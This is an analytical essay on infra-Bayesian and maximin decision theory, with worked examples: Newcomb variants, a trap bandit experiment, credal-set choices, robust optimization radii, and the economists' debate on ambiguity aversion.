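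One-boxing is not ratifiable in Aryal and colleagues' game. Once the policy is fixed, the odds that the opaque box is full are fixed too, and taking both boxes always adds $1. A learner that usually one-boxes but occasionally experiments will learn that two-boxing earns the extra dollar and will two-box more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, so the learner ends up with a policy that earns less.

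Ordinary learners have done better in other experiments. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified algorithms learned the action with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem. This can happen if the prediction tracks the action taken in each round, since one-boxing then usually coincides with a full box. Whether the infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage therefore depends on what the predictor bases its prediction on. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent only with the theoretical optimum in this test, not with a value-based learner.

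The theory also covers perfect predictors. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, Murphy chooses which policy the predictor expects. If the agent then acts differently, the prediction is contradicted and that branch loses all its probability. The post measures losses instead of rewards, so a branch without probability adds no loss and Murphy gains nothing by choosing it. Murphy therefore chooses the prediction that matches the agent's policy, so an agent that two-boxes gets only the small sum and an agent that one-boxes gets the full box. An earlier post, *Belief functions and decision theory*, gives contradictions an infinite reward, known as "Nirvana", so that Murphy avoids them.

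For a single game whose rules the agent knows, this construction just builds in the answer, since the modeller has decided in advance that wrong predictions do not count. But the same construction can be one hypothesis among many for an agent that plays repeatedly. If that hypothesis is true, the agent must learn to one-box to have low regret, even though nobody told it which game it was playing.

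The post also considers a problem in which evidential decision theory fails. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. An agent using evidential decision theory pays, because paying after receiving the letter implies that the house has no termites. But a policy of paying costs 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while a policy of refusing costs $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, as does an agent using causal decision theory.

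A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is a counterexample to Kosoy's claim on AXRP in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. In this version, a perfect predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. Murphy can choose the prediction that the agent would two-box, which leaves the second box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so nothing it does contradicts the prediction, and a policy of one-boxing on a full box guarantees no more than any other. In the theory's defence, a full box is impossible under this prediction, and it is debatable whether a learner should keep to a plan for a situation that its hypothesis rules out.

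### The trap bandit

The last experiment gives the infra-Bayesian agent something to learn. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and each arm is equally likely to be the better one. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The same two arms are still available after a catastrophe, so this is not an irreversible trap, despite the name.

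The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent treats safe and risky as a Knightian mixture but uses an ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward. "Greedy" agents take the action that currently looks best. Thompson sampling agents draw a hypothesis at random and act optimally under it, as Kosoy's delegating agent does. The table gives the total expected regret compared with an agent that knows the true world.

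| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 125.76 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 125.76 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 624 | 960 | 0.645 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 38.4 | 115.2 | 0.080 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 580.8 | 950.4 | 0.645 |
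| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 0.015 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one that is almost certain the world is safe. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian.

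The paper does not state the length of a run or the chance of a catastrophe, but we can infer both from the table. The largest regret in mostly risky worlds, 960, is 100 times the smallest, which suggests that a run lasts 100 rounds and each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret. A 1% chance of catastrophe gives exactly that figure, because the trapped arm's expected reward is then 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3.

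In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. If these inferences are right, the cautious agent learns which arm gives more reward and then avoids it, typically pulling the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds.

This happens because the risky world is the worst case for either arm. Let q be the agent's probability that a given arm pays better. Pulling that arm is worth 0.3 + 0.4q in a safe world and 0.3 − 9.6q in a risky one. Murphy therefore picks the risky world, and the agent prefers the arm with the smaller q. It acts much like a Bayesian who is certain that the world is risky.

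A Bayesian needs far less than certainty to be this cautious. If it gives the risky world a probability r, the arm is worth

0.3 + (0.4 − 10r) × q,

so a greedy Bayesian avoids the better-paying arm whenever r is above 0.04. On these inferred numbers, a prior of one half would have produced the same cautious choices. The misspecified Bayesian failed because its prior of 0.01 was below this threshold. It appears to have pulled the trapped arm until the first catastrophe proved that the world was risky. With a 1% chance per pull, this takes a median of 69 pulls, and a catastrophe occurs within 100 pulls in 63% of runs. The table's median of 624 corresponds to 65 pulls, and its catastrophe rate is 64.5%.

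The title's claim is therefore true of Bayesian agents with badly chosen priors, but the experiments do not establish it for classical reinforcement learning in general. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that caution reduces reward in safe worlds and that their implementation handles only small hypothesis spaces. They also say that their regret bounds remain linear, meaning that the loss relative to an agent that knows the true probabilities can keep growing by a fixed amount per round. By the weaker standard of maximin regret, the agent that always pulls arm 2 in the interval test has no regret, because it earns at least the guaranteed 0.4.

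Unlike IUCB, the implemented agent also doesn't learn by choosing optimistically among hypotheses. A test of the theory's main promise would give an agent several partial hypotheses and measure how quickly it learned to exploit the most favourable true one. Aryal and colleagues say that some extensions are under way, and their priorities include multi-step decisions.

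## How far the caution depends on the chosen hypothesis sets

In the trap bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better-paying arm because its designers had joined the safe and risky worlds in an unweighted mixture. If they had given the risky world a weight of 0.01 instead, the agent would have chosen like the greedy Bayesian with that prior. This suggests an objection to maximin reasoning as an account of caution:

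1. For a given utility function and list of policies, the agent's hypotheses and their weights determine what it chooses, apart from ties.
2. The theory does not specify which hypotheses to include, how wide to make their credal sets or how to weight them.
3. The agent is therefore only as cautious as its designer's sets make it.

The first premise follows from the decision rule. The second gives the designer a lot of freedom, because imprecise hypotheses can represent almost any cautious behaviour. Kosoy has described an unpublished theorem about a designer with a list of increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum expected utility for every possible environment. Under mild conditions, there is a hypothesis that makes a maximin agent satisfy as much of the list as it can.

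Suppose an agent has 50 cents and can stake any part of it, at even odds, on the next bit being 1. With linear utility and a credal set, it can always do best by staking everything or nothing. A designer who wants it to stake 25 cents can use an infradistribution with two corners, one with a scale of 3 on the bit being 0 and the other with a scale of 1 on the bit being 1. A stake of x dollars is then worth 3 × (0.5 − x) at the first corner and 0.5 + x at the second, and the smaller of these is largest when x = 0.25. A participant in the discussion of this example objected that the set seemed to rationalize the bet, when facts about the world ought to determine the set.

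The maximin rule also contributes to the caution. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) contains an example that helps separate the rule's effect from that of the hypothesis set. The credal set in the example contains every distribution in which state 3 has a probability of at most 0.3 and is no more likely than state 1.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
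|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5.9 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2.9 |

Act A is better than E under every distribution in the set, which rules out E. None of the other four acts is worse than a single alternative under every distribution, so all four remain candidates. Maximin picks D, while a rule based only on each act's best case would pick B. The maximin rule makes the choice pessimistic, but the set determines how bad each act's worst case is.

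### Larger sets do not always mean milder actions

The agent is a Bayesian when every hypothesis contains a single distribution. A completely ignorant agent, whose one hypothesis contains every distribution, isn't the most cautious, because all its actions tie if the same disaster could follow any of them. It then has no reason to prefer a careful action to a reckless one, and its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

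Between the extremes, enlarging a credal set cannot raise an action's guaranteed value, because Murphy keeps all the old options and gains new ones. The highest guarantee among the actions cannot rise either, but the action that provides it can change in any direction.

Suppose "go" yields an expected utility of at least 0.4 and "wait" yields 0.5, so the agent waits. If the designer adds a scenario in which waiting yields 0.1 and going still yields at least 0.4, the agent goes, and its guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the designer then adds a scenario in which going yields 0.05 and waiting yields 0.1, the agent waits again, and its guarantee falls to 0.1. Each addition makes the agent more pessimistic and reverses its choice.

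The agent doesn't prefer inaction for its own sake, so a new danger can be a reason to act. For instance, surgery may be the cautious choice once a doctor considers that a tumour might be growing quickly. A designer who wants the agent to avoid drastic actions has to build this into the utility function or the list of permitted actions, because widening the hypothesis set may have the opposite effect.

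As before, a prior can limit the influence of an added scenario. When the scenario in which waiting yields 0.1 is a separate hypothesis, the agent goes only if that hypothesis has a weight above one quarter. Putting the scenario into the original set instead has the same effect on this choice as giving it a weight of one.

Small changes at the edge of a set can also reverse a choice. Nehring (2009) retells Pascal's wager in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*. If God exists, a religious life is worth 9 to Blaise and a secular life −10. If God does not exist, they are worth −1 and 0. Blaise thinks the chance that God exists could reasonably be as high as 10% or as low as zero. If he applies maximin to this interval and must choose one life outright, the two tie, each with a worst-case expected value of −1. Raising the upper limit to 11% makes a religious life better, and lowering it to 9% makes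 a secular life better.

Nehring then adds rival gods, each of whom rewards only one faith. Following the wrong faith is worth −11, and Blaise is completely ignorant about which god exists, if any. Each faith now guarantees only −11, and a secular life guarantees −10. Blaise could also pick one of m faiths at random, which is worth −11 + 20/m if one of the gods exists. With five faiths this guarantees −7, so a maximin agent picks a faith at random if it can randomize privately. With more than twenty, it chooses a secular life. The choice therefore depends on how many gods are on the list, although Blaise has no evidence for any of them.

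### How learning limits the designer's influence

A learning agent can reject some of the designer's hypotheses, which these examples treat as final. If going always yields 0.4 and waiting has a fixed reward of either 0.5 or 0.1, an agent that treats the two rewards as separate hypotheses can wait once to find out which is true. An agent that has both in one set, from which Murphy chooses every round, always goes.

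The learner's benchmark is the best guarantee of any true hypothesis. Adding a hypothesis can raise this benchmark but cannot lower it, whereas adding a distribution to an existing hypothesis's set can lower that hypothesis's guarantee.

A larger class takes longer to learn, but the increase can be modest. In Appel and Kosoy's estimator, going from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises the limit β on the total squared forecasting error from about 12 to about 19 when δ is 0.01. The added hypotheses may also make the decision problem harder, an effect these figures do not include.

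A designer can use a general rule instead of picking the hypotheses by hand. Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction, considers every computable hypothesis and halves the weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. The usual justification is that the universe is simple, but a simple universe could not contain the method, because it is uncomputable. Kosoy proposes a bounded version for imprecise hypotheses, which assumes only that the universe has some simple properties that take little computation to evaluate and that an agent can exploit.

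This prior can contain both vague and more precise hypotheses about the same thing. Suppose an agent suspects that the odd bits of a sequence are slightly more likely to be 1, but cannot model the process that produces them. One hypothesis places no constraint on the odd bits, so an agent that relied on it alone would never bet on them. Another limits how often they are 0. Appel expects an agent with both hypotheses to bet occasionally on the odd bits and to stop if it keeps losing. It loses little if only the vague hypothesis is true, and profits if the more precise one is true.

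### What learning leaves undecided

The theory still requires at least one true hypothesis. A designer can always satisfy this by including the set of all distributions, but that hypothesis guarantees only the worst possible outcome. A more informative hypothesis can still be too vague to help. If the only true hypothesis is that going yields at least 0.4 and waiting at least 0, the agent can go forever and have no maximin regret, even if waiting would have yielded 0.9 every time. The agent would then miss 0.5 points in each round where going yields 0.4.

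Past results don't improve the worst case here, just as they didn't for the two arms whose odds could change every round. They did in the levers example, because Murphy couldn't change its initial choice. A designer who specifies a range of probabilities must therefore also decide whether the true value is fixed. A wrong decision can make the agent ignore useful evidence or trust misleading evidence.

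A simplicity prior still leaves some choices to the designer, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A claim that takes 20 more bits in one language than in another gets about a millionth of the weight in the first that it gets in the second. If every mistake is reversible, this difference stops mattering once the agent has enough evidence. In a short run, or where an early mistake is permanent, the choice of language may determine what the agent does.

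The hypotheses an agent can learn efficiently may not be the ones that describe danger. Many safety claims are inequalities that put an upper limit on the chance of something bad, and classes of inequalities can have very poor regret bounds. Rare disasters are also hard to learn about safely. To be 95% confident that an action causes disaster less than once in 10,000 trials, an agent with no other information needs about 30,000 trials without a disaster. If the true chance is exactly one in 10,000, the probability of at least one disaster in those trials is about 95%.

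A hypothesis can be simple and still dangerous to act on. For example, "This machine never fails" is shorter than an accurate description of the conditions under which the machine fails. A learner that is optimistic between hypotheses will act on the shorter claim until it observes a failure, unless the designer provides information that rules it out.

### Setting the size of a set from data

Robust optimization, the study of decisions that must hold up across a whole set of possible data, has several methods for choosing the size of a set. The simplest is to use a confidence interval. If an action succeeds in a fraction p̂ of n independent trials, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true chance of success lies within

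√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of p̂. Suppose the risky action wins 65 of 100 trials, and the safe action pays 0.5. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the radius is about 0.136. The risky action therefore guarantees about 0.51, and the agent takes the risk. At 99.9% confidence, the radius is about 0.195, the guarantee is about 0.455, and the agent plays safe. The data determine the width only after the designer has chosen a confidence level, and here that choice determines the action.

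The caution also depends on the number of sets. A robust MDP with ten states and four actions has 40 sets, one for each state-action pair. If each action has two possible outcomes and the designer wants 95% confidence that all 40 intervals are correct, the radius after 100 trials per pair is about 0.19, which again makes the safe action better.

Confidence sets for whole distributions can be wider than a decision requires. With ten possible outcomes and 100 trials, a standard bound at 95% confidence lets Murphy move about 22% of the probability from one group of outcomes to another. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can lower an action's expected reward by up to 0.22. But an agent choosing among ten actions only needs reliable lower limits on their average rewards, and with 100 trials per action, a margin of about 0.16 is enough. The designer can therefore choose a smaller set that still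 gives the guarantee needed for the decision, even if the set might not contain the true distribution.

Another method is to hold back part of the data, compute a policy for each of several radii, and keep the radius whose policy earns the most reward on the held-back part. This works well if future conditions resemble past ones. But it may yield a very small radius if the data contain no disasters, because caution then only reduces the measured reward.

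The designer also has to choose how to measure distance between distributions. Suppose a thousand flights have all landed safely, so the estimated chance of a crash is zero. Relative entropy, a common measure based on ratios of probabilities, puts every distribution with a positive chance of a crash infinitely far from this estimate, so a ball of any finite radius around the estimate excludes them all. If the measure is based on differences in probability, the ball includes distributions with a positive chance of a crash, up to a limit set by the radius. Two designers with the same data and the same confidence level could build agents that disagree about whether a crash is possible.

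All the formulas above allow for the error from a limited sample, but they assume that the trials come from the same process the agent will face later. If conditions change, or if someone responds to the agent's behaviour, the designer needs a wider set, and the old data alone do not determine how much wider.

### Whether a pessimistic prior would do as well

Bayesians face a version of the same objection. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that someone may find Savage's axioms a convincing reason to adopt a probability, but the axioms do not specify which one. Their example is John, a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his risk of developing heart disease within ten years and gets 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50% from five online calculators. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that without enough information to form a prior, it is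 more rational to admit this than to choose one arbitrarily.

Replacing the prior with a set doesn't remove the arbitrariness. John's interval runs from 25% to 53% if he uses all five calculators, but only from 25% to 27% if he stops after the first two. The set's one advantage is that the designer can err on the side of making it too wide, because any set that contains the true distribution provides a valid guarantee. A single prior has no comparable margin for error. But a wider set does not necessarily lead to a safer action, as the choice between going and waiting showed.

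A Bayesian with a suitably pessimistic prior can often match the maximin agent in a single decision. Suppose heart disease would cost John $100,000, and an insurer offers to cover the loss. If John has linear utility and uses the interval from 25% to 53% for his risk, he will pay up to $53,000. A Bayesian who gave the five calculators equal weight would put the risk at 36% and pay up to $36,000, but one who adopted the highest estimate would pay as much as John.

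Now suppose someone has the same interval for John's risk but would lose nothing if he fell ill. This person can buy a contract that pays $100,000 if John falls ill. The worst case for the buyer is the lowest risk in the interval, so they will pay at most $25,000. As with the urn bets, no single prior explains both choices.

Evidence also affects priors and hypothesis sets differently. In the trap bandit, a Bayesian agent that initially assigns 50% probability to the risky world avoids the higher-reward arm. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% per pull in that world, and the agent watches another player pull the arm 320 times without one. Its probability for the risky world falls to just under 4%, and it switches to the higher-reward arm. The infra-Bayesian agent never switches, because the risky world remains its worst case. This protects the agent if someone arranged the record to mislead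 it, but otherwise it gives up reward unnecessarily.

A Bayesian could get similar protection by assigning some probability to an opponent who behaves well at first and badly later, but would then need probabilities for when and how the opponent's behaviour changes. The infra-Bayesian designer can leave these probabilities unspecified, but must then assume the worst about the change. Using sets is therefore most attractive when a designer can state limits on an opponent's behaviour but has no good way of predicting it within those limits.

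### The economists' critique

Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities "ambiguity", and they have debated for decades whether aversion to it is rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity aversion leads to behaviour that most economists would consider absurd. Their critique appeared with several replies in a 2009 special issue of *Economics and Philosophy*.

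The draft *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) works out in full an example about sunk costs. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A gambler can pay $3 to receive $10 if the ball drawn is yellow. The gambler then learns whether it is yellow. If it is not, they bet on red or black and win $10 if they are right.

Paying $3 and planning to bet on red guarantees an average of 10 × 2/3 − 3 ≈ $3.67, because red and yellow balls make up two thirds of the total. Betting on black without paying guarantees an average of $3.33. A maximin gambler who keeps to the plan therefore pays the $3 and bets on red. If the price rises above $3.33, the gambler bets on black without paying. Yet once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the two situations differ only in money already spent, a sunk cost that standard economics says to ignore.

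The gambler would also bet on red if the yellow payout were free, so the example is less damaging than it looks. The bet on red makes sense as part of a plan in which yellow also pays, and the cost matters only because it determines whether the gambler buys that payout. But the gambler still lets a payout that is no longer possible affect the choice, as an infra-Bayesian agent does when it carries over the constants in its a-measures.

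Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that a theory can have any two of three features in full: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, making choices depend only on what is still possible, and ensuring that agents carry out their original plans. Infra-Bayesianism gives up the second. Siniscalchi thinks each combination is coherent and the critics' embarrassment reflects their own tastes. But he shares some of their misgivings about the combination infra-Bayesianism uses, because an agent may perceive ambiguity differently after receiving the same information in two different decision problems.

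Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that some ambiguity-averse agents would pay to avoid information, like a statistician who refuses to look at the data. Siniscalchi answers that such an agent is trading off the value of information against the value of committing to a plan. If it could commit to any plan, information would never hurt it, because it could commit to ignoring the information. An infra-Bayesian agent that follows its original policy has this commitment, so the objection has little force against it unless the environment responds to whether the agent is informed.

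Al-Najjar and Weinstein's third argument bears most directly on the choice of sets. In ordinary life, people who offer bets often know more than those who accept them, or can influence the odds, so caution about unknown odds is a good habit. They suggest that people misapply this habit to urns that nobody can manipulate. They cite an experiment by Halevy in which 96% of subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to it. This correlation fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, and it concerns how people behave, which infra-Bayesianism is not meant to explain.

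Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument suggests that designers should make the hypothesis set wide where someone could exploit the agent and narrow elsewhere. A wide set is therefore easier to justify for buying from a used-car dealer than for betting on an urn in a laboratory. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would model the dealer with game theory, so that the dealer's knowledge and incentives determine how much caution is appropriate. That is preferable when the agent knows enough about its opponent. But Kosoy's motivating cases include opponents too complex for the agent to model, and the designer may then have to rely on limits to what the opponent can do. Game theory also does not help when the world is too complex to predict but contains no opponent.

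Nehring accepts much of the critique but proposes a different response. He takes the set to consist of the priors that are reasonable given the evidence, so the agent's tastes play no part in choosing it. Such an agent often cannot say which of two actions is better. He argues that it should then look for a choice it can defend without arbitrarily favouring one prior, as Blaise does when he rejects all the faiths because he has no grounds for singling one out. He treats maximin only as a "semi-rational" approximation, which results from requiring the agent's choices to be consistent across different lists of options.

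His proposal would answer the second premise of the objection if there were an agreed standard for reasonable priors. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that Bayesian methodology does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. A designer who replaces each prior with a set still has to answer both questions and decide which uncertainties the agent should be able to resolve through learning.
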